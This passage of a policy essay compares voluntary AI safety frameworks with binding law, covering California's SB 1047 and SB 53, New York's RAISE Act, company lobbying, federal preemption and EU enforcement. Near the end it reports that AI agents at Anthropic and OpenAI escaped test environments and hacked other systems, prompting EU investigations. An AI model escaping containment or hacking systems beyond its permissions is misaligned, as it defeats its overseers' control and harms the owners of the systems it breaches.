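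Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. It also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public dependent on the judgment of a reviewer who needs Anthropic's permission to see the evidence.

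Anthropic also volunteered bad news. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic revealed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he changed his mind because Anthropic was disclosing alarming things it did not have to disclose. A company that only wanted to look safe would probably have kept quiet about the gap.

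### California: a veto, a commission and a weaker law

California's SB 1047 is a better candidate for substitution than any of the bills on hazardous biology, because it passed both houses of a legislature. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

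OpenAI argued in a letter to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill would slow innovation. Google, Meta and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it. Companies' voluntary promises were not the main argument against the bill. Wiener used them to support it, saying that it only made companies do what they had already promised, much as supporters of the recombinant DNA bills had used the NIH guidelines.

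In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of their use and was not based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do. The same day he announced a different kind of substitute, a group of experts who would help develop "workable guardrails". Their report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener used it to write a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

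| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main duties of the developer | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Safety plan, ability to shut down, yearly outside audit, no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for later violations |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow its own framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
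| RAISE Act, New York | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against the largest models since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

By the four tests, SB 1047 was clearly available as a binding rule, and its replacement, SB 53, was weaker. SB 53 requires no outside audit and doesn't forbid any release. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom the maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Newsom announced the expert group as part of his answer to SB 1047, which is some evidence that the group made the veto easier. But most of the industry and prominent members of his own party opposed the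 bill, so he might well have vetoed it anyway. The group's work then led to a law within a year, much faster than the Warnock inquiry did. California therefore lost a year and some strict provisions, probably more because of lobbying than expert advice.

SB 53 also made company frameworks part of the law. Each large developer writes its own framework, and the state can fine developers that don't follow theirs. This gives force to promises that a company could previously ignore, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less or write vaguely.

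In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model without the safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work independently for long periods. A university accused of violating the Common Rule could not defend itself this way, because the federal government wrote the rule.

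New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed a version in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after legislators accepted lower fines and text closer to California's milder law, which had by then become an argument for weakening New York's.

### What the companies lobbied for

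Federal disclosure records show that the newer companies took up lobbying quickly. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent more than $24 million in 2024. The records don't break these sums down by bill or include state lobbying, so the companies' letters and submissions are better evidence of what they wanted.

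| Company | Position on SB 1047 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused to sign |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported the bill | Signed only the chapter on safety and security |

Anthropic's amendments weakened SB 1047. The company asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and the legislators largely agreed. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, before it passed.

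OpenAI came closest to openly proposing voluntary cooperation in place of law. In its March 2025 submission for a national AI plan, it suggested that companies enter a voluntary partnership with the federal government and receive relief from state AI laws in return. That August, it asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. These requests are direct evidence that OpenAI tried to substitute voluntary commitments for state law. California still enacted SB 53, although the law lets developers meet its incident-reporting requirement through an equivalent federal rule.

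People in the industry have also funded election campaigns. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the main donors to Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes state AI laws. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, when he ran for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Because industry money supports both sides, it is too simple to say that "the industry" is preventing regulation.

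### Federal override

Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The privacy group EPIC has contested every such move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

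A bipartisan House draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, require the main laboratories to undergo an audit twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

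The same kind of dispute helped defeat the Recombinant DNA Act in 1978. It is harder to settle now because states have already passed laws that their supporters don't want to lose. President Trump also opposes new restraints, and said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the Democratic gains in the midterm elections to leave the mixture of state laws in place but thinks they could bring a federal standard. Neither the president's opposition nor the dispute over state laws depends on what companies have promised, so voluntary frameworks are at most a minor reason Congress has not acted.

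### Europe's powers and the research exemption

In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow voluntary codes of conduct, without penalties at first, instead of binding rules. France and Germany hoped to protect their young AI companies. The European Parliament insisted on binding duties, and the Act of 2024 included them.

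The code that the EU published in July 2025 has a different purpose from the code the three governments wanted. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but the Act's duties bind them either way, and signing is the simplest way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter requires much of what company frameworks already contained, such as risk thresholds, model evaluations and a named person responsible for each risk. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices match this code and California's law, and said that its own framework goes beyond both in places. Voluntary rules supplied some of the law's content, as they had for embryo research in Britain.

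Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate the largest AI models, restrict their sale and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026). Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

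The Commission may find that the law doesn't cover what happened. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers the testing of unreleased models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for these laws, has a similar limit. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers models in internal use only in some cases. American law on dangerous pathogens has a comparable gap between possessing an organism and experimenting on it.

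### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

The first difference is who funds the work. Federal agencies paid for nearly all recombinant DNA research in 1977, but investors and customers pay for the leading AI models. Washington could stop disputed virus experiments in 2014 by withholding grants, but it has no similar way to stop a training run. Its recent funding condition on AI threatened states that regulate the technology. Without a statute, the alternative is a company's promise, which carries no outside penalty and is weaker than the NIH guidelines ever were.

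Reviewers in biology aren't fully independent either, but a university that takes federal money for research on people must keep its IRB. OpenAI's new assessors know far more about their subject than an IRB's typical outside member, but the company decides whom to invite and can end the arrangement. The call for an international AI regulator, which Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, is an attempt to close this gap. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes another attempt, a letter in which twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and keep a pause in place until independent oversight exists. OpenAI had already resumed its frontier training when they wrote at the end of October.

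Competition also makes voluntary restraint harder. OpenAI has proposed that all developers show that their safeguards work before they pass agreed limits on capability, because a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). DNA suppliers support a screening law for a similar reason. OpenAI's proposal does not specify the exact limits, and a shared promise without an enforcer would have the same weakness as the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

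AI also changes faster than the biology of the 1970s did. More than two years passed between Asilomar and the reassuring findings at Falmouth. OpenAI confirmed that Astra had critical hacking ability less than four weeks after suspecting it. A statute with fixed technical limits could go out of date between two sessions of a legislature, which is a good reason to let companies or a regulator update the details. But the 1978 bill had already shown how a law could let officials revise its standards, so the speed of change does little to justify having no statute.

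New evidence weakened the case for a law on recombinant DNA, but in 2026 the evidence on AI strengthened the case for an AI law. AI agents escaped from their test environments, and OpenAI's written argument that its training was safe proved wrong.
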